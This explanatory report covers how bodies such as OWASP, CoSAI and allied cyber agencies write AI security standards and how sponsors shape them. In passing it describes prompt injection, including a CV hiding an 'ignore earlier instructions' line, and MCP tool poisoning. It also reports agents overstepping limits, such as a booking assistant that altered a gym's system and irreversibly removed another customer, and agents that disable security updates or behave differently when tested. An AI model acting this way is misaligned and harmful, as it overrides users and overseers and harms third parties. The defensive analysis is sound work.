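# Vendor-neutral standards for AI security and safety: how industry bodies write them and how sponsors affect them

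## What AI security and safety standards are and who writes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) security and safety standards set out how organisations should build, buy and run AI systems so that attackers cannot misuse them and the systems do not cause harm by themselves. Government agencies write some of these standards. Volunteer projects, company alliances and standards bodies write most of the others, usually with money or staff time from firms that sell AI or products to protect it.

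An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent that handles a company's purchasing can send a message to a supplier and approve the invoice, whereas a chatbot would only draft the message. A company that wants to use such an agent might start with the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it together, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), called it the five allied countries' first joint cyber security guidance specifically on agents.

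The agencies describe an organisation almost exactly like this company. It gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did the work. The agencies advise treating agents as part of ordinary cyber security, never giving them broad or unrestricted access, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that took the last point literally would not let an agent approve payments.

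The agencies' document ends with a list of 31 further resources, in no order of priority. Twenty come from the agencies themselves. The other eleven include a British government code of practice, a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), baseline security requirements from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the American non-profit MITRE, and two top-ten risk lists from OWASP, a volunteer-based software security project. The agencies also say that AI agents are risky partly because of "the immaturity of relevant standards".

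The reading list also soon became incomplete. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* that OWASP had moved "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system too much power, from sixth to third place in its 2026 list. In October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents. In November, OWASP released a new edition of its guide for builders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*.

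### Security, safety and the ground they share

AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers, so the hijacked purchasing agent is a security failure. AI safety means preventing harm that comes from the systems themselves. The paper *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by intent, as older branches of engineering do, with safety covering unintentional harm and security covering deliberate attacks.

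GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident that involved no attacker. An Australian gym customer asked an AI assistant to book classes. The assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. It did what the user asked in a way the user had never approved, which researchers call specification gaming.

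The attack discussed most often in guidance on AI agents is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, works in a similar way, but programmers can stop it by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks there will probably never be a complete fix. The advice is therefore to limit what the system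 can do when someone fools it, and to distrust any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection.

One document can cover both fields because that remedy applies to both. Narrow permissions would have contained the hijacked purchasing agent and kept the gym assistant away from other people's bookings. The six agencies therefore treat attacks and misbehaviour together. Alongside stolen credentials, they discuss an agent that switches off security updates because its goal is to keep a server running, and agents that behave differently when tested. They recommend systems engineering methods that analyse safety and security together. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the October practices run from preparation and detection through to recovery and reporting. An organisation has to contain a rogue agent before knowing whether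 an outsider or a badly worded goal caused its behaviour.

### From advice to law

People in the field often use "standard" for all of these texts, though the texts differ in who approves them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

Guidance is advice, such as a risk list, a framework or a white paper, that its publisher approves and nobody is obliged to follow. A company that ignores it may still have to explain why after a breach. A specification describes how a technology must behave so that other products can work with it. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Its maintainers decide what goes into it, and a product that departs from it may fail to connect.

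A standard, in the broad sense, is a document that sets out requirements or practices for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved or an industry has widely adopted. The two best-known such bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define the term more narrowly in *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019). Under their definition, a recognised body must have approved the text, and its authors must have reached consensus. OWASP's lists do not meet this definition, no matter how many companies use them. Even a formal standard is voluntary until a law or contract cites it.

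Certification is a statement by an outside auditor that an organisation or system meets specified requirements. A company without a certificate breaks no law but may lose customers who insist on one. Legislatures and regulators make laws, and a company that ignores them risks fines or exclusion from the market.

A document can move up this scale without a change in its wording. In the European Union, harmonised standards are written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calls these standards the easiest way for a company to follow the law. The people who draft them, including engineers sent by their employers, are therefore doing something close to lawmaking.

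### Four kinds of author

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which draws on the historians Yates and Murphy, engineers set up national standards bodies in the early twentieth century, international bodies followed during and after the Second World War, and industry consortia spread with the internet from the 1980s. Volunteer security projects and government cyber agencies now write standards alongside these groups.

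| | Who may join | Who pays | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer project (OWASP) | Anyone willing to contribute | Sponsors, donors and members; employers who give staff time | Project leaders and active contributors | Free risk lists and guides |
| Company consortium (CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI) | Organisations, usually as paying members; sometimes individuals | Member companies | A governing board and technical committees, often with seats for the largest sponsors | White papers, specifications, software |
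| Formal standards body (ISO, IEC; in Europe CEN and CENELEC) | Experts whom national bodies send | Membership fees, sales of standards, experts' employers | National members, by set voting rules | Standards and technical reports, mostly for sale |
| Government agency (NIST, CISA) | Agency staff; outsiders may comment | Taxpayers | The agency | Free guidance and frameworks |

Each arrangement has a weakness that comes from its design. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that ISO and IEC give every national delegation an equal vote, which lends their texts legitimacy, but that they work slowly and typically revise a standard only every five years. They also earn money by selling their standards, so most of the texts are behind a paywall. Fort would like government AI safety institutes to play a larger role, because they have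 their own technical staff and do not depend on those sales. A volunteer project can publish faster and for free, but it relies on people with time to spare, and their employers often pay for that time. A consortium has money and engineers, but its members can stop paying.

The different kinds of author also draw on one another's work. David C's post on prompt injection for a British government agency cited OWASP's ranking of the threat and arranged its advice to match ETSI's requirements. Government guidance can therefore include wording drafted by volunteers or company engineers.

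### Why competitors write rules together

Companies that compete for the same customers have several reasons to share this work. Sharing saves money, because each company would otherwise have to work out much the same precautions against problems such as prompt injection, which affects every product built on a language model. A common standard can also make products compatible. The maker of an agent wants it to work with thousands of outside tools, and toolmakers do not want to write a separate connection for every agent. Shared standards also help persuade buyers. A purchasing department can rarely test an AI system itself, and it has more reason to trust a checklist that many companies and outsiders wrote than one from the seller.

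Hadfield and Clark (2026) observe in *Regulatory Markets* that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to technical standard-setting organisations, because legislatures struggle to translate legal aims into technical requirements. A company that helps write a voluntary standard may be writing the technical part of a later law. It may also hope that a credible voluntary standard will persuade lawmakers that no law is necessary.

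Companies want a common text for these reasons, but each has its own interests in what the text contains. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies offer their internal policies, and the closer the final text is to a company's policy, the less that company has to change. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," Shrishak said. Corporate Europe Observatory opposes the influence of large technology firms and relied on interviews with just over ten people, so its account is good evidence of how the advantage works but weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome.

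Companies that sell security products also have a stake in what standards require. A control is a specific measure that an organisation takes to reduce a risk, stated so that someone can check it. A control against prompt injection might require a filter that screens everything the model reads, or strict limits on what the agent can do. Both are defensible, but the first creates customers for companies that sell filters, and the second for companies that sell access management. An expert from either kind of company could argue in good faith for the remedy they know best.

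### Consensus and the six principles

Most of these bodies say they work by consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity is not required, so a single objector cannot block a text indefinitely, but a narrow majority is not enough to approve one. Someone still has to judge which interests are important and when opposition is sustained, and a group has to take part in the process to sustain opposition.

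The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a fuller test. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, since member governments are supposed to base their technical rules on them, but the agreement left open which standards count as international. In November 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing them:

- Transparency: the body makes its plans, drafts and results easy to find and leaves time for written comments. ISO/IEC recommend that national bodies allow at least 60 days.
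- Openness: participation is open without discrimination at every stage, from the first proposal to the final approval.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and it seeks to reconcile conflicting views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets real regulatory and market needs, keeps up with science and does not distort competition.
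- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- Development dimension: the body helps developing countries to take part in practice as well as on paper.

A WTO staff paper, *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018), traces the principles through 260 regional trade agreements and calls this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years. *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, a page from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, presents the two organisations' procedures as a way of safeguarding the principles. Weiss (2016) instead concludes that a standard is international because of the process behind it, not the name of the body that wrote it. ASTM, an American standards developer outside ISO and IEC, published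 that argument and stands to gain from it. Still, the decision lists qualities of a process and names no approved bodies, so anyone can hold a consortium or a volunteer project to the same six principles, although neither has to meet them.

### Neutral between sellers, or independent of the industry

Vendor neutrality means that guidance should favour no seller's product, design or business model. A text can favour a seller without naming a brand, for instance by requiring a feature that only one company offers. The third WTO principle is similar, since it forbids favouring particular suppliers.

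Vendor neutrality does not prevent a standard from favouring all suppliers at once. Every large AI developer could, for example, agree on a rule that the customer, and never the developer, must guard against prompt injection. The rule would be vendor-neutral because no seller would gain an advantage over another, but customers would carry the whole burden. Independence from the industry is a separate quality, which depends on whether customers, workers, the public and governments have enough influence to change a text that all the sellers like.

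Hadfield and Clark call this second problem a "democratic deficit". Many choices about AI, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency, are choices about values, and they argue that leaving these to industry standard-setters takes them away from people whom voters can hold to account. Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic, and the two propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Their criticism does not depend on that proposal, and it matches what critics of the industry such as Corporate Europe Observatory say.

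Capture, the strongest term for failure in a rule-making body, means that the body serves the interests of those it is supposed to guide or bind. A body can be captured by one company or by an industry acting together. Rivals have good reason to notice and resist capture by one company, but little reason to resist capture by their industry, because they share in the gain.

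## How volunteers write OWASP's lists of AI security risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is one of the easiest of these bodies to join. This online community publishes free guides and tools for securing software, with support from an American non-profit, the OWASP Foundation. Its best-known publication lists the ten most critical risks to web applications. In May 2023 volunteers began a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and agents. Steve Wilson, then at Contrast Security, contributed the first version, according to OWASP's project page.

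The effort has since grown into the GenAI Security Project, which runs more than a dozen smaller projects. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the project had passed 30,000 members, a count of people who had joined on LinkedIn. Hundreds of experts contributed to the latest list, and a much smaller core team organises the work.

### From candidate entry to published list

The project published its timetable, drafts and votes while writing the 2025 edition, so readers can follow each step. OWASP (2024) planned to start in April 2024 and publish on 1 October. Participants first voted on the ten existing entries. From 15 May to 15 June, anyone could propose a new entry by filling in a template on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its files. This produced 34 candidates, which OWASP presented in its June newsletter before a second vote.

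The core team of sixteen named volunteers then had to merge overlapping candidates. Two proposals concerned AI agents, and two others concerned leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application's developer gives to a model. In the July newsletter, OWASP's editor suggested covering these leaks in three existing entries, but the project eventually gave them their own entry.

Each surviving entry had a named lead, who collected suggestions from a Slack chat channel and wrote the text. In late September, OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) listed thirteen drafts, one marked for removal, and set a deadline of 4 October for the leads to finish. One volunteer was leading four of the drafts. The page also included an instruction to avoid the word "insecure" in titles, because a title should describe a vulnerability, so "insecure output handling" became "improper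 output handling".

OWASP sent its newsletter readers a link to a final ballot of twelve candidate risks and asked them to choose ten. The vote closed on 15 October. "Backdoor attacks" and "insecure design" were not on the final list, which OWASP published on 19 November, seven weeks late.

According to OWASP's guide for volunteers, contributors do not have to be OWASP members. The invitation to the final ballot set no qualification for voters and no limit on how many could come from one company. The voters were therefore the people who followed the project closely enough to see the invitation and chose to answer it. This open vote meets the WTO's principle of openness, but it does not ensure that the voters resemble the people who build or use AI systems. The timetable had no separate period for outsiders to comment on a finished draft, such as the 60 days that ISO/IEC recommend, so outsiders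 who wanted changes had to ask for them during drafting.

The 2026 edition began with a public survey in February, and OWASP (2026) released it on 3 August. Wilson and Rock Lambros led the work, and for the first time the team checked the vote against a record of actual failures. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built software classifiers to sort the incidents by type of risk, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The leaders explained that one noisy year of data should be able to move an entry when the gap was wide, but should not outweigh practitioners' collective judgement.

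However, the published order cannot come from a plain weighted average of ranks. Voters put prompt injection first, but the incident data alone would have left it outside the top ten, so its average rank would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. If both put it second, its average would be 2 and it would rank above prompt injection. The team must then have combined a finer measure than rank, such as the share of votes, or used its own judgement at the end.

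### Three editions compared

CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* covers each entry in the 2023 edition. Eight of that edition's ten risks remain in some form in 2026, though often under a new name.

| Entry in 2026 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 8 |
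| Supply chain | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 | 3 (training data poisoning) |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 | 4 (model denial of service) |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | 9 (overreliance) |
| Hidden context exposure | 8 | 7 (system prompt leakage) | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 | – |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 | 2 (insecure output handling) |

The other two entries from 2023 were insecure plugin design and model theft. The volunteers added vector and embedding weaknesses to the list in 2025 because developers had begun connecting models to searchable stores of documents and wanted advice on securing them.

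Excessive agency has ranked higher in each new edition. An application has this weakness when its model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, as the hijacked purchasing agent did. The entry ranked eighth in 2023, when most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools. Attackers could manipulate these applications into embarrassing their owners but not into approving payments.

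By the summer of 2024, contributors were proposing separate entries for agents. The newsletter's editor pointed out that agents act autonomously by definition, which tied them to the existing entry on excessive agency. The project therefore expanded that entry, and OWASP explained in November that developers were building systems that acted with less direct human oversight. The entry rose to sixth, then to third in 2026, when the incident data supported the voters' ranking. It now refers readers to a separate list for agents.

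Not everyone accepts the new ranking. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, argued that nobody can guarantee a model will resist manipulation, but a company can limit in advance which records the model can reach. The two positions are partly compatible, since an agent could have wide freedom to repair one system and no access to others. Maccherone's objection applies most strongly to approval steps that stop an agent at every action.

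### A risk list and a specification for agents

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, at a meeting of about 400 people in London. According to Invicti, OWASP's LLM list covers a model used as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that uses tools, keeps memories between sessions and has effects elsewhere. The agentic list opens with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to achieve, and ends with "rogue agents".

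The Agentic Security Initiative, a team within the GenAI Security Project, wrote the agentic Top 10. OWASP describes the list as "globally peer-reviewed". Another OWASP group had already drawn up ten core risks for a scoring system, and OWASP's manual for that system describes the agentic Top 10 as largely based on them.

The Agent Control Standard came from outside OWASP. Its founders published version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026. The Business Wire announcement named two coordinators, Lambros and Michael Bargury, both of Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. Other vendors, including Pillar Security, helped write the standard. The founders later donated it to the GenAI Security Project, which announced the donation in September.

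The Agent Control Standard is a specification, like MCP, whereas OWASP's risk lists are advice. Fogel (2026) writes in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that the agentic Top 10 catalogues how agents fail, while the new specification standardises how to control them. Fogel works at Pillar, a vendor that is building the specification into its own platform.

The specification requires an agent platform to provide "hooks", points where outside software can step in while the agent is working. In the design in the Agent Control Standard's repository, a "guardian agent" supervises an "observed agent" and can block or change what it does. Suppose a purchasing agent is about to pay an invoice. The platform would pause at a hook and pass the proposed payment to the guardian, which would check it against the company's rules and could refuse any payment over a set amount. The specification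 also covers a common log format and an inventory of the agent's components. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* stresses that a company could carry the same rules from one agent platform to another.

Two companies can follow the same risk list in entirely different ways. With a specification, engineers can test whether a product provides the required hooks. A specification also has more direct commercial effects than a risk list, because a design choice can suit one supplier's existing product and force a rival to rebuild its own. Despite its name, the Agent Control Standard is too new to count as a standard even in the broad sense.

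### Scoring a single flaw

A top-ten list ranks kinds of risk, but a security team also has to decide which flaws in its own systems to fix first. For ordinary software, it can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to what an agent could do with the flaw. The training organisation SANS described an early version that averaged the CVSS score with a second score for the agent. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) introduced the current version in March.

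Version 0.8 uses two equations:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to change itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

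In one of the manual's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. This scores only 2.1 under CVSS, because little data leaks and nothing crashes. The assistant scores 1 on six factors, including memory and the use of ordinary language as instructions, 0.5 on autonomy and 0 on the other three, for a sum of 6.5. With the multiplier at 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding the original 2.1 gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and counts as high severity. Strong defences would reduce it to 4.7, or medium. The manual concludes that, in a case like this, the company should restrict the agent before working on the underlying flaw.

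The formula pushes scores together at the top of the scale. The CVSS scores in the manual's ten examples run from 2.1 to 9.4, and three count as critical. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven count as critical. The AIVSS scores would give a team with many flaws to fix less help in choosing between them, and the manual advises against treating small differences within a band as meaningful.

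The mitigation factor caps scores at 6.7 (10 × 0.67) when defences are strong, so a company that claims strong defences never has to report a high or critical score, however serious the flaw. The manual requires such defences to be validated and consistently enforceable, but someone has to judge whether they are, and a seller of security products has an interest in a favourable judgment. The figure of 0.67 was chosen by consensus, and the manual calls it provisional until companies report how well defences work in practice.

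### The AI Exchange and the standards committees

The OWASP AI Exchange is a separate project with a closer connection to formal standards. It began as OWASP's AI Security and Privacy Guide, according to Bhagyashree's *OWASP AI Security and Privacy*, and now has more than 200 pages on threats to AI systems and controls against them. OWASP presents it as a resource for people who write standards and people who secure systems.

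Anyone can suggest a change to the text on GitHub, but the volunteers who write it work in a Slack group that people must apply to join, according to OWASP's page for contributors.

The Exchange lists ISO/IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC among its collaborators. Volunteers can use these ties to offer wording to a committee, but the committee's experts decide whether to use it, and OWASP has no vote on the result. Still, a ready-made description of an attack and its controls is useful to a committee that would otherwise have to write one. The Exchange also lists helping to develop standards and regulations as one of the benefits for sponsors.

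### How far to trust the ranking

Practitioners can report a risk before anyone has recorded an incident. In a 2024 interview reposted by Malware News, Wilson said the team surveyed experts to learn about "emerging risks" that might be missing from its data. In 2023 there was hardly any data to use, so a list based on incidents alone would have been of little use to the first companies to deploy these models.

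Incident data can draw attention to risks that experts overlook. In 2026, the vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that looks credible enough to act on. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Invicti suggests that practitioners were still thinking of a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, whereas an agent may pass that answer straight to another program. The incident data carried a quarter of the weight and helped lift misinformation from ninth to seventh. OWASP relies much more on data for its web application list, using test results from IT and security companies and filling only two of the ten places by survey.

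Prompt injection's low incident count is harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the volunteers who wrote the 2026 list think companies fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. Victims may also fail to notice an attack, or a database may file it under its result, such as leaked data. A count of successful attacks cannot separate these explanations, but records of attempted attacks, including those that defences stopped, would help.

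Expert rankings also vary with the group that makes them. The agentic Top 10 ranks the hijacking of an agent's goal first. The AIVSS manual puts the matching risk last, though it claims to list risks in descending order of severity as assessed by experts. When the AIVSS team surveyed its own contributors in December 2025, they placed that risk among the top three. The average scores for the ten risks spanned only 31% of the possible range. The team took this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but it could equally mean that the contributors disagreed and their answers cancelled out. Either way, the difference between fourth and sixth place gives a company little reason to treat one risk as more serious than the other.

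Many of the people involved work for firms that sell protection against the risks on the lists. All eleven of the LLM project's first sponsors sold security products or services. Itamar Golan, a member of the core team for the 2025 list, was also chief executive of Prompt Security, one of those sponsors. Lambros helped lead the 2026 list while working at Zenity, and OWASP's page for that list includes Zenity's co-founder, Bargury, among the workstream leads. Wilson is now an executive at Exabeam, another security company. In March, OWASP (2026) reported that larger companies had bought five former sponsors, and cited this as evidence of its role "in shaping the AI security market". In the same announcement, Fujitsu said it uses the project's guidance to develop its own scanning products.

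This overlap gives companies an opportunity to influence the lists, but it is partly unavoidable, because people who defend AI systems for a living know the attacks best. The 2026 list offers mixed evidence of such influence. Its main advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the damage. That suits Zenity better than early sponsors such as Lakera, which sold software for screening prompts. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which sells no such products, gave much the same advice. The vote and the incident data also agree on excessive agency, the entry closest to Zenity's business. But all of the sponsors gain from a list that persuades companies to spend more on AI security, and a vote among security professionals is unlikely to correct for that.

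The project calls itself "industry-neutral". Its co-founder Scott Clinton said in 2024 that sponsorship helps it keep providing open and neutral resources, and the founders of the Agent Control Standard stress that no single company owns or controls the specification. The project's openness supports its claim to neutrality better than these statements do. It put the raw results of its mid-2024 vote on GitHub, where anyone could check the count, and in 2026 it checked its voters' judgments against outside evidence and published the disagreements. If it also published voters' employers, outsiders could check whether people who sell a remedy for a risk rank that risk higher than others do.

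## How company-funded consortia choose and draft their guidance

Anyone who saw OWASP's invitation could vote on its final list of risks. In a company consortium, the paying members usually make the final decision, and their employees do most of the writing.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes its rules in enough detail to show how a company-funded consortium chooses and drafts its guidance. It began with Google, which published its Secure AI Framework, a guide to protecting AI systems, in 2023 and then spent about a year recruiting other companies, according to Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. CoSAI launched on 18 July 2024 with 14 founding sponsors. OASIS Open (2024) listed six of them as Premier Sponsors: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. The other eight included Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. By June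 2025 the coalition had 45 partner organisations, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025).

OASIS Open, which hosts CoSAI, is a non-profit standards consortium with no connection to OWASP. It supplies staff, mailing lists, licences and basic voting rules. It can also approve a project's specification as an OASIS standard and pass it on to ISO or IEC.

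### What CoSAI covers

CoSAI's founders set its scope in the *OP Charter* (2024), which covers threats such as stolen models, poisoned training data and prompt injection. The charter excludes misinformation, hallucinations, bias, hateful content, and the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages. OWASP's list, unlike CoSAI's papers, offers advice on problems such as a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy.

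A practical argument for the narrow scope is that security engineers can agree more easily on how to protect a model than on what it should be allowed to write. But the scope also leaves out several harms that the public tends to blame on developers, some of which fund CoSAI.

Within this scope, the governing board decides which workstreams to set up. CoSAI has four:

- Software supply chain security: tracing where models and data came from and whether anyone has tampered with them.
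- Preparing defenders: deciding what to invest in as attackers and defenders both start to use AI.
- Risk governance: a list of risks and controls, with a checklist and scorecard for companies.
- Secure design for agents: patterns for building AI agents that attackers cannot easily take over.

A technical steering committee then plans each workstream's output with the board. Contributors can propose changes to a workstream's scope, usually through its lead.

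### What a sponsor's seat decides

The fees and rights below combine CoSAI's *Join Us* page with its governance rules and OASIS Open's handbook for projects.

| | Annual fee | Can propose text | Seat on the technical steering committee | Vote on the governing board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a GitHub account | None | No, but can comment and report errors | No | No |
| Contributor who has signed a licence agreement | None | Yes | Only if the board appoints them | Only as the committee's representative |
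| General sponsor | $1,300 to $31,500, by size and type | Yes | Founding sponsors only | One |
| Premier Sponsor | $70,000 | Yes | One | One |

A company with fewer than ten employees pays $2,600, and one with 2,000 or more pays $31,500. Universities and non-profit trade associations pay $1,300.

A university that pays $1,300 has one vote on the governing board, the same as Google, and no company can buy a second. The board controls the budget, approves every official paper, and decides which work to put forward as an OASIS standard or send to bodies such as ISO. Companies can, however, buy a seat on the committee that supervises the drafting.

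CoSAI's (2024) rules, adopted in August of that year and updated in October 2025, allow each Premier or founding sponsor to choose one member of the technical steering committee. The board also appoints at least two members who represent no sponsor, up to a limit of one per workstream, so four workstreams allow four such members. In January 2026, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) listed ten Premier Sponsors, whose appointees could outvote those four without help from any other founding sponsor.

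Two rules limit the power of any single company. No organisation may hold more than one voting seat on the committee, and the committee must choose its representative on the board from the non-sponsor seats, so that no sponsor has two votes on the board. These rules protect vendor neutrality but do little for independence from the industry, because the companies can still outvote everyone else when they agree. Company employees also chair both bodies. David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco lead the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic lead the committee.

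CoSAI lets anyone join a workstream, submit text and discuss proposals, whether or not their employer is a sponsor. Contributors can also become maintainers, who review other people's changes, or lead a workstream. They cannot vote on whether a finished paper becomes an official CoSAI publication unless they also hold a seat on the committee or the board.

### One paper, from proposal to approval

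CoSAI's best-documented paper is about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to programs called servers. Each server offers tools, such as a database search or a payment function. Anthropic developed the protocol, and CoSAI's workstream on agents wrote the security advice.

A new topic in CoSAI's workstream on agents starts with a short form on GitHub. The proposer describes the idea, estimates the work, and lists any drawbacks and alternatives. If nobody objects within three days, the workstream's leads decide whether to take it on.

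Drafting then proceeds by "lazy consensus", meaning a change goes through unless someone objects. Anyone proposing a major change must allow at least seven working days for comments. Lazy consensus saves many meetings, but an engineer whose employer pays for time on the project is more likely to notice a change in time to object than a volunteer who checks the mailing list once a month.

Lazy consensus does not apply to the final decision. The workstream's leads first secure the contributors' agreement, then send the paper to the committee and the board for a simultaneous five-day review. A majority of all the committee's voting members must approve it. The board then holds a three-to-five-day call for consensus, and a vote can follow if someone requests one. Outsiders can read and comment on drafts throughout but, as with OWASP's lists, they have no separate period to comment on the finished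 text.

The board approved CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* on 8 January 2026, and OASIS announced it on 27 January. The paper describes 34 threats in twelve categories. Nineteen are conventional, such as stolen passwords, and eight are known threats that take a new form with MCP. The other seven come from MCP's design. In "tool poisoning", for example, an attacker changes the description that a model reads when it chooses a tool. The attacker might add an instruction to a payment tool's description that leads a purchasing agent to copy every invoice to an outside address.

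Most of the paper's advice is familiar from other security guidance. It recommends that companies give each server as few permissions as possible, treat everything a model reads or writes as untrusted, run risky tools in isolation, check the origin of software before installing it, and log what agents do. It also recommends narrow tools, so that an agent can run an approved database query but not an arbitrary one. The paper warns against relying on users to approve each action, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

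The people who had time for this work came mostly from companies. The paper names 30 people as leads, editors, contributors or committee chairs, and 28 of them have a company beside their name or in their email address. Seven work for IBM and four for Anthropic. None is listed with a university, a government agency or a consumer group. Sarah Novotny, one of the two listed without a company, was a workstream lead, so the rule that leads need not come from sponsors has some effect.

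Anthropic therefore helped to review its own protocol. One of the paper's three editors worked there, as did one of the two chairs of the committee that had to approve the paper. The paper still attributes seven threats to MCP's design and recommends changes. Anthropic's engineers also knew the protocol well and could help to fix it. But an outsider would need to compare the published drafts with the final text to tell whether the group softened or dropped any criticism.

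The paper also recommends trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield a program from other software and even from the machine's owner. It mentions Intel's and AMD's versions, and one of the workstream's four leads works for Intel. Naming both companies keeps the advice neutral between them, but both would gain if customers followed it.

The paper lists running MCP servers and clients in these environments among the things organisations "must" do. Molloy and Wampler (2025) are more cautious in their summary, *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, although Ian Molloy of IBM also led the workstream. They recommend remote attestation, which checks that a protected environment is running the expected software, only "where feasible". (Their page is dated September 2025 but reports the board's approval, so someone must have updated it later.) There is no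 sign that Intel's employee pushed for the stronger wording, and the technical case for such protection is sound. Still, a small company that runs one MCP server on a laptop would have good reason to ask for "should", and none of the listed authors had the job of representing such companies.

Parts of the paper were also out of date less than seven months after the board approved it. Molloy, posting as imolloy, listed the changes it needed in *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, after a new version of MCP came out in July. That version removed the opening exchange that set up a session between application and server, and it began to phase out three other features that the guidance might mention.

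CoSAI can produce white papers quickly partly because they are guidance rather than standards. To become an OASIS standard, a specification needs two 14-day notices, a special majority vote of the board, at least three statements from organisations that have used it, and further approval by OASIS. Under CoSAI's template, white papers fall outside this process.

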